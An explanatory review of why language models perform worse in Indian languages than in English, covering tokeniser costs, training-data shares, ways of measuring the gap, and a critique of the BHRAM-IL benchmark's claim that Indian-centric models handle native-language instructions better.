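# Multilingual alignment gaps in non-Indian language models, and whether native-language instruction tuning closes them

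## What alignment means here, and how language enters training

Large language models generate text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Developers train most of them largely on English, but people use them in many other languages, usually with worse results. India is a good place to study this problem because it has 22 official languages and several companies that build models for them. These Indian-centric models include Krutrim-2, Navarasa 2.0 and Sarvam-M. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude, Gemma, Qwen and Llama serve users worldwide.

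*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, December 2025), a benchmark in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English, reports that models were less accurate when the instructions were in an Indian language instead of English, and that the drop was smaller for Indian-centric models. It concludes that Indian-centric models are "better aligned with native-language inputs" and that other models need stronger multilingual alignment. Whether that is right depends on what "aligned" means, how one measures the drop, and when in training a model learns a language.

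### Following instructions and refusing harm

In the everyday sense, a model is aligned with a Marathi speaker if it follows instructions given in Marathi. If asked in Marathi to put five battles in date order, separated by commas, it should reply in Marathi with those five battles in that order and format.

Safety alignment, by contrast, is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) call a model safe if it avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content and remains useful.

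It is possible to measure the two separately. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, put the same harmful requests to GPT-4 in many languages and sorted the responses into harmful, harmless (the model saw the intent and declined) and irrelevant (the model missed the point). They then computed

$$\text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all}}, \qquad \text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}$$

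In nine languages with plenty of data, GPT-4's following rate was 98% to 100% and its harmful rate 0% to 2%. In nine languages with little data, the following rate was 65% to 82% and the harmful rate 25% to 38%. A language that did well on one measure could still do badly on the other. Javanese had the second-best following rate in the low-data group (79%) but also the second-worst harmful rate (34%). The harmful rate excludes irrelevant responses, so a model that cannot make sense of a request does not count as unsafe. GPT-4 is now an old model and these rates are out of date, but the distinction between the two measures still holds.

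The claim about Indian models concerns only instruction following. The benchmark's questions cover facts, arithmetic, reasoning and language tasks, but include no harmful requests. A model could lose no accuracy when instructed in Odia and still help an Odia speaker do something dangerous.

### Where languages enter training, and where they run short

Developers rarely publish how much of their data is in each language. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, is a partial exception, because Meta published some of this information for most stages of training.

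Before a model can process text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments or single characters. Most current tokenisers build their vocabulary by merging strings that recur often in a sample of text, so they split a language that is scarce in the sample into small pieces. For Llama 3, Meta added 27,744 entries to an older OpenAI vocabulary. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that 48.5% of the text used to create those entries was non-English, a far larger share than at any later stage.

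Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted what the splitting costs. They took 2,009 professionally translated sentences and divided the number of tokens in each Indian language by the number in English:

| Tokeniser | Hindi | Marathi | Gujarati | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4.43 | 4.61 | 6.74 | 9.73 |
| Mistral-Nemo and Sarvam-M | 1.79 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 12.93 |
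| GPT-4o | 1.57 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 5.01 |
| Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.43 |

At the same price per token, an Odia text costs almost thirteen times as much as its English counterpart with Mistral-Nemo's tokeniser, and the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) holds about a thirteenth as much Odia as English. Sarvam-M is an Indian-centric model, but its token counts are identical to those of Mistral-Nemo, a general-purpose model. A model can therefore be Indian-centric at only some stages of its training.

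It is less certain that the extra tokens also make answers worse. Arimbur and colleagues did not measure answer quality, and they note that fewer tokens do not by themselves make a better model. *IndicDBBench* (2026), which tests whether models can turn questions in Indian languages into database queries, finds that accuracy falls further below English where a question needs more tokens, with a correlation of +0.59 across 24 pairs of model and language. Those pairs are not independent, and *IndicDBBench* treats token counts as one contributing factor among others.

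The next stage is pretraining, where a model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens. Most of this text is English. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), Llama 2's pretraining data was 89.7% English, with about 2% in other human languages, and Llama 3 raised the multilingual share to 8%. The share is not obviously higher in newer models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) puts it at 5% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, while the model it introduces used 7.2% German alone in its main pretraining phase. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 11 languages in the multilingual data for NVIDIA's larger model, and Hindi is the only Indian one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA also translated web pages from nine languages into English to get more high-quality English text.

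Some languages make up a low share of training data partly because less text is available in them. *ÜberWeb* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, counts 699 million Russian documents in a large public web collection, against 22 million in Hindi and 15 million in Bengali. But low shares also result from developers' choices. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swiss project behind Apertus trained its first models on 15 trillion tokens spanning more than 1,000 languages.

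A shortage of pretraining data should show up first as missing knowledge. If a fact appears only in Odia newspapers and the pretraining data doesn't include them, later tuning will not supply it. The shortage also leads to poor comprehension. Shen and colleagues attribute both the harmful and the irrelevant responses they recorded to scarce pretraining data.

The percentage alone is a poor guide to performance, though. DatologyAI's models did well in 13 languages with under 8% multilingual text, after the company carefully selected that text for each language. DatologyAI sells this kind of selection, so it has an interest in the result. It also compared its models with other developers' models, which differed in size and amount of training as well as in data. Its better-controlled evidence comes from smaller training runs on half English and half another language, where only the selection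 of the text changed. Carefully selecting the English half raised scores in the other language by a relative 3.9% on average, and carefully selecting both halves raised them by much more. The tests used multiple-choice or similar formats on models that had only been pretrained, so the results are evidence about knowledge and reading, not instruction following.

Continued pretraining trains a finished model on large amounts of new text, often in one neglected language, so English goes from the majority of the training text to a minority. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a Hebrew model whose mix kept 25% English, partly to limit "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier skills under new training. Meta trained a branch of Llama 3 further on 90% multilingual tokens, then used it to collect better non-English annotations. The mix at this stage needs enough of the new language to narrow the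 original model's gaps while keeping enough English to protect its existing abilities.

Up to this point the model has only learnt to continue text. Instruction tuning teaches it to respond to requests, using example requests paired with good responses. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that 3.01% of these examples were multilingual, covering seven languages, of which only Hindi is Indian. Human annotators supplied 2.4% of the multilingual examples, or roughly seven in every ten thousand instruction-tuning examples overall. The rest of the multilingual examples came from converted datasets, translated reasoning problems and the model's own filtered outputs.

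Two years later, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) still found in *English is Not All You Need* that training pipelines after pretraining "remain predominantly English-centric". Efforts to fix this do not always include Indian languages. *Multi-SFT* (2026) offers 502,818 examples in five European languages. The first Apertus release included far more examples, with 1.4 million multilingual ones and another 944,000 in low-resource and regional languages (*Apertus*, 2025).

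Too little instruction tuning causes different failures from too little pretraining. The model may have learned the answer but give it in English to someone who asked in Gujarati, or give it in the wrong format. Strict scoring marks both as failures, just as if the model had never learned the answer. Wrong-language answers seem easier to fix, since *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that multilingual instruction tuning corrected them.

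Preference optimisation then trains the model on comparisons between responses, so that it favours the better one. Of Llama 3's comparisons, 5.19% were multilingual and 81.99% were general English. The 5.19% can't be compared directly with the earlier 3.01%, because percentages at different stages count different things. For smaller languages, the data may not exist. *EstLLM* (2026) found no preference dataset in Estonian and used an English one. There was some reason to expect this to work, since an earlier Finnish project had done about as well with English comparisons alone as with English and Finnish together.

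Refusals may not carry over so easily. Developers teach refusal through both instruction tuning and preference optimisation, and a shortage of examples at either stage could lead a model to answer requests it should refuse. Lemofouet and colleagues name the lack of native-language preference data as one cause of safety failures.

For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA's instruction tuning included about 45,000 English safety examples, plus about 15,000 machine-translated ones in each of German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. Hindi is in the model's pretraining data but not in this safety set. If the model refuses harmful requests in Hindi, the refusals presumably come from cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour trained in one language appears in another. Meta, by contrast, did tune Llama 3 for safety in Hindi.

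### Three ways to measure a gap

Write $S(p, q)$ for a model's score when the instruction is in language $p$ and the question in language $q$. An English prompt wraps an English instruction around a question that may be in another language. A native prompt has both in the same language. For an Indian language $L$, the prompt-language drop is

$$D = S(\text{en}, L) - S(L, L)$$

The questions are the same on both sides and only the instruction changes. The language gap compares English questions with the same questions in $L$. With English prompts throughout it is

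$$G = S(\text{en}, \text{en}) - S(\text{en}, L)$$

Retention is a ratio instead of a difference. Applied to a change of prompt, it is

$$R = \frac{S(L, L)}{S(\text{en}, L)}$$

The choice between points and ratios can reverse a ranking. Take two models with invented scores:

| | English prompt | Native prompt | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 72 | 8 points | 0.90 |
| Model B | 10 | 8 | 2 points | 0.80 |

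Model B is worse on retention, since it lost a fifth of its starting score and model A lost only a tenth. Model B looks four times as robust when the drop is measured in points, but it started with only 10 points to lose. A small drop in points is therefore weak evidence of good alignment when the starting score is low.

Retention has its own faults. One point of noise changes model B's retention by 0.10 and model A's by barely 0.01. Retention also improves if the English score gets worse while the native-language score stays the same, although this benefits no users. It seems best to report both measures alongside the raw scores.

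The prompt-language drop and the language gap measure different problems, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a model scores 90 on English questions and 50 on the same questions in Odia, whichever language the instruction is in. Its language gap is 40 points, but its prompt-language drop is zero because it follows Odia instructions as well as English ones. It probably needs more Odia text in pretraining. Suppose another model scores 60 on English questions, 58 on Odia questions with an English prompt, and 45 on Odia questions with an Odia prompt. Its language gap is only 2 points, but its prompt-language drop is 13. Adding Odia examples to instruction tuning looks like the obvious remedy.

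Someone who writes only in Odia meets both problems at once, and the two measures add up to what that person experiences:

$$S(\text{en}, \text{en}) - S(L, L) = G + D$$

The conclusion about Indian-centric models is based on $D$. A model can have a very small $D$ and still be a bad choice for an Odia speaker if $G$ is large or if its scores are low in every language.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text or annotated data for training, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens with two national languages that have about 29 million and 18 million native speakers. One has 2 million Wikipedia articles and the other has 5,500.

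They sorted the world's languages into six classes by how much raw text and labelled data (text that people have annotated for a task) each language has. They measured raw text by Wikipedia pages and labelled data by two dataset catalogues. The table gives their counts. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) is the source for the number of languages in class 3 and for the classes of Telugu, Urdu and Hindi.

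| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Telugu |
| 2 | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Konkani, Zulu |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Bengali, Urdu |
| 4 | Much raw text, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Hindi, Russian |
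| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

India's languages are spread across most of this scale, so a result for Hindi may not hold for Bhojpuri. A language's number of speakers doesn't determine its class. Ivanova (2026) notes in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba, with 47 million native speakers, is in class 2, while Polish, with 40 million, is in class 4.

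The classes date from 2020 and count datasets regardless of size, and not everyone uses them. Shen and colleagues treat Urdu as low-resource although it is in class 3, and *ÜberWeb* calls even Hindi comparatively low-resource. When two studies disagree about "low-resource languages", it helps to check first which languages each one tested.

The evidence bears on three questions. Is the Indian-centric models' advantage real, or does it come from low starting scores and one benchmark? Does safety alignment done mostly in English transfer to other languages? And does tuning a model in its users' own languages close the gaps, or do they originate in pretraining, so that instruction tuning and safety tuning cannot fix them?

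## The benchmark that produced the claim about Indian models

Terdalkar and colleagues presented BHRAM-IL, a benchmark for measuring hallucination, at a Mumbai workshop on AI for Indian languages. Hallucination usually means fluent but false output, but they count any answer that is in the wrong language, or in the right language but incorrect. The comparison between Indian-centric and other models was a side result, covered in one sentence of the results and two of the conclusion.

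### The questions and the models

The full collection has 36,047 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. For lack of computing resources, the team tested models on only 10,265 of them, spread over nine tasks:

| Task | What the model must do | Questions used | Primary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Give a short factual answer | 1,950 | Exact match |
| Indian facts | The same, about India | 1,135 | Exact match |
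| True or false | Judge a statement | 985 | Exact match |
| Date order | Put five historical events in order | 980 | Kendall's τ |
| Maths | Give a number or short expression | 875 | Exact match |
| Reasoning | Choose the right option | 705 | Exact match |
| Ill-posed questions | Answer, or reply that the question is invalid | 1,825 | Exact match |
| Named entities | Label people, places and organisations | 805 | F1 |
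| Word order | Rebuild a jumbled sentence | 1,005 | Kendall's τ |

One ill-posed question is "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?", since Indian states have chief ministers instead. The paper lists only 850 questions for this task, apparently because it leaves out the valid questions mixed in with the faulty ones. The conference poster by Terdalkar and colleagues gives 1,825, the figure that brings the total to 10,265.

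Every question exists in all five languages, except in the named-entity task, which has no English version. A language model drafted the factual questions from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and most of the other tasks reuse existing datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then translated most of the material from English. Bilingual annotators reviewed about 10% of the items, so most of the translations were never checked by a person. The team used the error patterns from that review to make some automatic corrections.

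Translation errors have a limited effect on the claim about Indian models. They lower scores by similar amounts under English and native-language instructions, so they mostly cancel out of the prompt-language drop. They do inflate the language gap, because the English originals contain no translation errors.

The team tested 14 open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. Ten are general-purpose: Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Mistral-NeMo, five sizes of Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS. The other four are two versions each of two Indian-centric models, Krutrim-2 and Navarasa 2.0. One version stores each parameter in 16 bits, and the other is quantised, storing each in roughly 4 bits to save memory. Any claim about "Indian models" from this benchmark is therefore based on two models. The team tested no closed models such as Claude or Gemini.

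Every model received every question twice, once with an English prompt and once with a native prompt. Both times, the model also received an instruction to reply in the language of the question.

### How the benchmark scores an answer

The primary score depends on the task. Exact match gives credit only if the answer is the same as the reference answer, after some tidying of spaces and punctuation. F1, used for named entities, combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true entities that it found. Kendall's τ measures how well an ordering agrees with the correct one:

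$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Five events make ten pairs. If a model swaps two neighbouring events and orders the rest correctly, nine pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ is 0.8. The team rescaled all its measures to run from 0 to 1.

Under exact match, a model that names the right river but spells it unusually scores zero, and so, in general, does a model that answers a Gujarati question correctly in English. Terdalkar and colleagues therefore also report a language-corrected fuzzy score. If a model replies in the wrong language, they compare its reply with the reference answer in the language the model used. They also accept small differences in wording if the two strings are similar enough. In most subject areas of the general-facts task, the average primary score is around 0.1 and the corrected score around 0.4.

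The primary score is closer to a user's experience, while the corrected score is closer to a measure of the model's knowledge. The corrected score allows both answers in the wrong language and small differences in wording, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much of the problem was due to language.

The third measure is the share of replies in the wrong language. Native prompts reduced this share for 11 of the 14 entries, including the 16-bit version of Krutrim-2, where it fell from 28% to 18%. It rose from 36% to 42% for Mistral-NeMo, and slightly for the smallest GPT-OSS model and Gemma 3 1B.

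This works oddly for true-or-false questions. The team classed more than half of the replies to them as being in the wrong language, presumably because models wrote "True" in English in response to a Hindi or Odia statement. Yet for statements about technology, 54% of replies were in the wrong language and the primary score was still 0.58, so some of those replies must have received full credit. The team also describes true-or-false as the easiest task, although the average score was about 0.52, roughly what random guessing would get.

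### Testing the claim against the scores

The table gives the overall scores for the most relevant models. The number after a general-purpose model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Drops are in points, with one point equal to 0.01.

| Model | Primary score, English → native | Drop | Retention | Corrected score, English → native | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-2, 16-bit | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0 | 100% | 0.49 → 0.48 | 1 | 98% |
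| Krutrim-2, quantised | 0.30 → 0.27 | 3 | 90% | 0.49 → 0.46 | 3 | 94% |
| Navarasa 2.0, 16-bit | 0.07 → 0.06 | 1 | 86% | 0.20 → 0.17 | 3 | 85% |
| Navarasa 2.0, quantised | 0.07 → 0.06 | 1 | 86% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 4 | 80% |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 0.19 → 0.11 | 8 | 58% | 0.35 → 0.25 | 10 | 71% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.31 → 0.27 | 4 | 87% | 0.51 → 0.45 | 6 | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 → 0.37 | 4 | 90% | 0.58 → 0.55 | 3 | 95% |
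| Qwen3 8B | 0.42 → 0.35 | 7 | 83% | 0.60 → 0.56 | 4 | 93% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.40 → 0.36 | 4 | 90% | 0.55 → 0.53 | 2 | 96% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.44 → 0.40 | 4 | 91% | 0.61 → 0.58 | 3 | 95% |

In their results section, Terdalkar and colleagues claim only that the drop is smaller for Navarasa 2.0 and particularly Krutrim-2 than for non-Indian models "with a similar number of parameters". This is right for Krutrim-2, which has 12 billion parameters. Both of its versions lost less than the two general-purpose models of that size, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma 3 12B, on both the primary and corrected scores. The margin over Mistral-NeMo is wide, but the quantised version's margin over Gemma 3 12B is one point on the primary score and three on the corrected score.

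The paper's conclusion leaves out the words about size and compares Indian models with "others" in general. This broader claim barely holds on the primary score, measured in points, where every Indian-centric entry lost at most 3 points and every general-purpose model lost at least 3. It fails on the corrected score, where GPT-OSS 20B lost 2 points, a smaller loss than three of the four Indian-centric entries had. GPT-OSS 120B retained about 95% of its score, compared with about 94% for quantised Krutrim-2.

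The qualifier matters because size also has a strong effect. The five Gemma 3 models come from the same developer and series, and their retention on the corrected score rises steadily with size: 69% at 270 million parameters, 71% at 1 billion, 85% at 4 billion, 88% at 12 billion and 95% at 27 billion. A general-purpose model can apparently get better at following Indian-language instructions just by being bigger. Krutrim-2 does have a real advantage, since at 12 billion parameters its retention is about the same as the 27-billion Gemma model's, but using a larger model is another way to get a small prompt-language drop.

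Navarasa 2.0 is much weaker evidence. Its primary score was only 0.07, so it could not have dropped 8 points as Mistral-NeMo did. Its retention of 86% is also very uncertain, because the published scores are rounded to two decimals. A fall from 0.07 to 0.06 could be a fall from 0.075 to 0.055 (73% retention) or no fall at all. The corrected scores are more informative because they are a little higher. On those, Navarasa 2.0 retained 80% to 85%, while Qwen3, which is close to it in size, retained 93%. So even the limited version of the claim doesn't hold for one of the two Indian-centric models, unless the drop is measured only in points rather than as a percentage.

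Navarasa 2.0 also needed different prompts. It often gave empty or malformed replies to the ones used for the chat models, so the team rewrote them with separate headings for the instruction, the input and the response. This makes its absolute scores hard to compare with those of other models. Comparing its English-prompt and native-prompt scores with each other is fairer, but a model that has trouble producing valid replies is a poor test of alignment with any language.

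#### How much of this could be noise

The paper gives no error bars, but the number of questions allows a rough estimate. Most of the 10,265 questions are translations of one another, and only about 2,700 are distinct. A score near 0.3 therefore has a standard error closer to one percentage point than to the half point it would have if all the questions were independent. Some of this error cancels in the drop between the two prompts, since both use the same questions.

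Krutrim-2's two versions provide a more practical check because they are the same model at different precision, yet one lost 3 points on the primary score and the other lost none. Either quantisation particularly damages the ability to follow Indian-language instructions, or the drop can vary by a few points for reasons largely unrelated to language. The team ran larger models on a data-centre GPU and smaller or quantised ones on a laptop, which it acknowledges could introduce variation. If such variation is around 3 points, Krutrim-2's lead over Mistral-NeMo would hold, but its lead over Gemma 3 12B on the primary score might not.

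A second problem works in the other direction. For an English question, the "native" prompt is the English prompt. About 18% of the questions used are in English, and the overall scores seem to include them in both conditions, since running 14 models with two prompts on all 10,265 questions would produce the poster's total of more than 280,000 evaluations. If the scores on English questions stayed the same, the drop on Indian-language questions was about 23% larger than the table implies.

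Including the English questions affects retention most for models that are much better in English. Mistral-NeMo scored 0.58 on English questions and between 0.26 and 0.33 on questions in the Indian languages, figures that match its overall corrected score with English prompts. Without the English questions, its average would fall from about 0.30 to about 0.18 when the prompt changes, so it would retain roughly 59% of its score instead of 71%. Krutrim-2's retention would change less because its scores are more even across languages. Excluding the English questions would therefore probably make Krutrim-2 look better against Mistral-NeMo than the published calculation does.

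#### A small drop and a good score

Krutrim-2 had only a small drop, but several models still scored higher. With native prompts, its corrected score was 0.46 to 0.48, slightly ahead of Gemma 3 12B at 0.45. GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.53, Gemma 3 27B 0.55, Qwen3 8B 0.56 and GPT-OSS 120B 0.58. Qwen3 8B is smaller than Krutrim-2 and lost 7 points on the primary score when the instructions changed language, but it still finished 6 to 8 points ahead of Krutrim-2.

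Much of that lead comes from maths. Qwen3 and the GPT-OSS models scored about 0.8 on the maths task, and every other model scored below 0.3. About a twelfth of the questions are maths, so maths accounts for at least 4 points of Qwen3's overall lead over Krutrim-2. This part of the lead matters for help with school algebra in Marathi, but probably not for questions about local history.

Krutrim-2 may even be the better choice for local history. It did slightly better than GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 on facts about India, though both beat it on general facts. Terdalkar and colleagues take this as a sign that models built for India capture local knowledge better. That seems plausible, but the advantage is in knowledge, whereas their conclusion concerns native-language instructions.

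The research group's own project page, Sambhashana's *Benchmarking hallucination recognition and assessment across Indian languages (BHRAM-IL)*, claims less than the paper. It reports that Indian-centric models are more stable in language but lag in complex reasoning, and it does not mention alignment. Even the greater stability is hard to see in the scores. With native prompts, Krutrim-2 replied in the wrong language 17% to 18% of the time and Navarasa 2.0 did so 20% to 21% of the time. The rate was about 18% for the two largest Gemma models and 16%, the lowest of all, for Llama 3.2, which has only 3 billion parameters.

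### Differences between the four Indian languages

The paper also reports that native prompts slightly improved accuracy in Hindi and Marathi and marginally reduced it in Gujarati and Odia. This is hard to reconcile with the overall scores. The corrected score, averaged over all 14 entries, fell from 0.42 with English prompts to 0.37 with native ones, and no entry improved.

Suppose the statement about the four languages were true of that average. English questions have the same prompt in both conditions, so they should contribute nothing to the fall. Hindi and Marathi would contribute small gains. Gujarati and Odia, with about a fifth of the questions each, would then have to account for all of it:

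$$\frac{4.9 \text{ points}}{0.204} \approx 24 \text{ points}$$

That is a loss of about 12 points in each of the two languages, or more if Hindi and Marathi gained anything. A 12-point loss is too large to call marginal. The same calculation on the primary score gives a loss of about 9 points in each language.

The sentence most likely describes some of the tasks, not the overall average. On the reasoning task, native prompts raised scores a little in most languages. The sentence may instead refer to a different score. The paper shows most of its results by language in charts, without the averages needed to check this, but someone could calculate them from the evaluation results the team has released. Until then, the reported gains are weak evidence that Hindi and Marathi speakers are better off writing their instructions in their own language.

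The losses are clearer in Odia, where the average score fell with native prompts from 0.41 to 0.34 on reasoning and from 0.37 to 0.27 on ill-posed questions. An average over all four languages hides these losses, so it is not a reliable guide for Odia speakers.

Models also scored much lower on the ill-posed questions in the Indian languages (around 0.38) than in English (0.57). Following native-language instructions better would do little to close that gap.

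This task is the closest BHRAM-IL comes to testing refusal, since a good model should decline to name the Prime Minister of Gujarat. But it tests whether a model can spot a false premise, which is a different skill from refusing a harmful request.

### Krutrim-2 and Mistral-NeMo

The most informative comparison in the benchmark is between Krutrim-2 and Mistral-NeMo, which have the same architecture and size. When the instructions changed language, the 16-bit version of Krutrim-2 stayed at 0.29 on the primary score, while Mistral-NeMo fell from 0.19 to 0.11. The difference presumably comes from their training.

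Krutrim, the company behind the model, belongs to the Indian group that owns the ride-booking service Ola. Its model card, the page that describes a published model, dates the training to between December 2024 and January 2025. Training had three parts:

- Pretraining on web pages, code, maths, books, synthetic text and Indian-language text. In a technical post, Krutrim puts the Indian-language portion at hundreds of billions of tokens and says that it varied the mix of data from stage to stage.
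- Instruction tuning on a wide range of tasks, including factual recall, maths, reasoning, coding, creative writing and safety.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one method of preference optimisation, which the company used to improve helpfulness, safety and reasoning.

Several aspects of Krutrim-2's training could explain why it held up under native prompts. Training on far more Hindi and Odia text might have helped it understand the instructions. The instruction tuning might have included many requests in Indian languages, though neither document gives their share. DPO might have taught the model to follow the requested format. BHRAM-IL cannot separate these explanations, because the team evaluated finished models and trained none of its own.

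#### Did Krutrim-2 start from Mistral-NeMo's weights?

The answer affects how much one can learn from comparing the two models. An architecture specifies the number of layers, their width and how they connect, so two models can share one without sharing any learned parameters, or weights. If Krutrim started from Mistral-NeMo's weights and trained them further, comparing the two models is something like a before-and-after test of all of Krutrim's training. If it started from scratch, the models share only an architecture, and Mistral's own choice of data becomes another difference between them.

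The model card and the technical post both describe Krutrim-2 as built on the Mistral-NeMo *architecture*, but neither gives the source of its initial weights. The best evidence of their source is from NVIDIA, which developed Mistral-NeMo with Mistral AI. In *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers*, an NVIDIA blog post from around October 2024, Dhupar wrote that Krutrim was developing a multilingual Indian model "using Mistral NeMo 12B", and described Mistral NeMo as a language model rather than an architecture. The timing fits Krutrim-2, although the post does not name it.

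The tokeniser is another hint that Krutrim-2 started from Mistral-NeMo's weights. *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier and smaller Krutrim-1, for which the company trained a tokeniser from scratch to suit Indian languages. Its documents mention no new tokeniser for Krutrim-2. Keeping an existing tokeniser makes most sense when also keeping the weights that were trained with it. Krutrim-2 therefore probably started from Mistral-NeMo's weights, but Krutrim has not confirmed this in either document.

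#### What else changed between the two models

Krutrim compared its model with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-NeMo on a number of other tests. These are a developer's tests of its own product, but they help to show how broad the differences are:

| Test | Mistral-NeMo | Krutrim-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Following English instructions (IFEval) | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| English academic knowledge (MMLU) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
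| English trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment in Indian languages | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Choosing causes and effects in Indian languages | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Logical inference in Indian languages | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The first row shows that Krutrim-2 also follows *English* instructions much better than Mistral-NeMo does. Some of its steadiness in BHRAM-IL could therefore come from following instructions better in general, rather than from special alignment with native-language inputs such as Hindi or Odia. In the next two rows, Krutrim-2 did worse on two tests of knowledge in English, which suggests that the extra training hurt its performance there.

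BHRAM-IL's own scores also support this. With native prompts, 16-bit Krutrim-2 leads Mistral-NeMo by 23 points on the corrected score. It leads by 14 points with English prompts, so more than half of its advantage is present even without native-language instructions. The claim about alignment concerns the remaining 9 points.

The 9-point difference also depends on which model Krutrim-2 is compared with. Mistral-NeMo had the largest drop in the benchmark on both scores and was one of only three models whose wrong-language replies increased. When Krutrim-2 is compared with Gemma 3 12B instead, the difference in the corrected drop is 5 points for the 16-bit version and 3 for the quantised one. Gemma 3 is also an imperfect comparison because its architecture and training data are different, but the smaller difference suggests that Mistral-NeMo's weakness explains part of the 9 points.

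Krutrim isolated the effect of one training stage once, with Krutrim-1. Kallappa and colleagues gave the same small amount of instruction tuning to two versions of the model, one after ordinary pretraining and one after continued pretraining. Human raters scored both versions' answers in seven kinds of task across the main Indian languages, and the version with continued pretraining did substantially better. Since the tuning data was identical, the improvement must have come from the additional pretraining. This result makes it risky to attribute Krutrim-2's small prompt-language drop to instruction tuning alone, but it doesn't explain that drop, because the test was done in-house on a different model and the raters judged overall quality.

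## Whether other benchmarks find the same advantage

Other benchmarks for Indian languages mostly translate the question, so they measure the language gap rather than the prompt-language drop that BHRAM-IL measured. They can't directly confirm or refute the claim about Indian-centric models, but they do test a broader claim, that the performance of a model built for India drops less than that of other models when people use it in an Indian language.

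### Database queries

In *IndicDBBench*, models answer questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard database query language. The 20 databases hold Indian public data on subjects such as crops, vaccinations and the census. One question is which districts in Chhattisgarh grew more than 828.55 kg of rice per hectare in 1970. A model gets credit only if its query returns the same result as the reference query. Only the question changes language, while the instructions and the names of tables and columns stay in English.

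In the main experiment, four general-purpose models scored 9.0 points lower on average when the question was not in English. The team then tried four more models on 500 tasks per language, including Sarvam 105B, a large model from the Indian company Sarvam:

| Model | English | Average of five Indian languages | Language gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 20.0 | 13.0 | 7.0 points | 65% |
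| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2 | 30.6 | 18.6 points | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8 | 44.3 | 6.5 points | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.2 | 48.1 | 6.1 points | 89% |

Measured in points, Sarvam's gap is close to those of the two GPT models and much smaller than Gemma's. But Sarvam scored only 20 points in English, so its drop to about 13 was a loss of more than a third. The GPT models lost about an eighth of their English scores.

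Sarvam's retention is slightly better than Gemma's, but the difference could easily be due to sampling error. With 500 tasks, a score of 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If Sarvam's true English score were 1.8 points higher, its retention would be 60% instead of 65%.

The raw scores matter more to users than the gap. Gemma scored more than twice as high as Sarvam in each of the five Indian languages, so someone querying a database in Marathi would be better off with Gemma despite its larger gap. Sarvam scored 20% in English, which suggests that it has trouble with this kind of SQL in any language. The task is therefore a poor test of how well Sarvam understands Marathi.

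### Following checkable instructions

In *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) test instruction following more directly. Their prompts contain conditions that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs or a word that must appear twice. They translated part of the benchmark from an English test into 14 Indian languages, changing some details to suit Indian users. To compare languages, they used the 321 prompts whose translations native speakers had accepted in all 14.

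Here the whole request is in the Indian language, so the difference from English combines the language gap and the prompt-language drop. Unfortunately, none of the 22 models in the study is Indian-centric. The results are still useful as a standard for Indian-centric models to beat:

| Model | English | Average of 14 Indian languages | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 94% |
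| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 72.0 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.5 | 60.6 | 68% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 77.3 | 38.8 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 | 47% |

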